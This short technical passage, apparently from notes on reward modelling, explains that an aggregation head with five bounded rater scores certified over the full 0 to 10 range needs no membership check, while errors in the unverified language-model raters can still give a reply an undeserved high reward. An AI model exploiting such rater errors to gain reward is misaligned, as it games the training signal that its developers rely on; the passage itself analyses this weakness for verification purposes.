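An aggregation head with bounded inputs doesn't need a membership check. If a developer limits each of five rater scores to the range from 0 to 10 and certifies the head on that whole range, no reply can take the head's input outside the certified region. The scores still come from unverified language models, so errors in them can give a reply a higher reward than it deserves.
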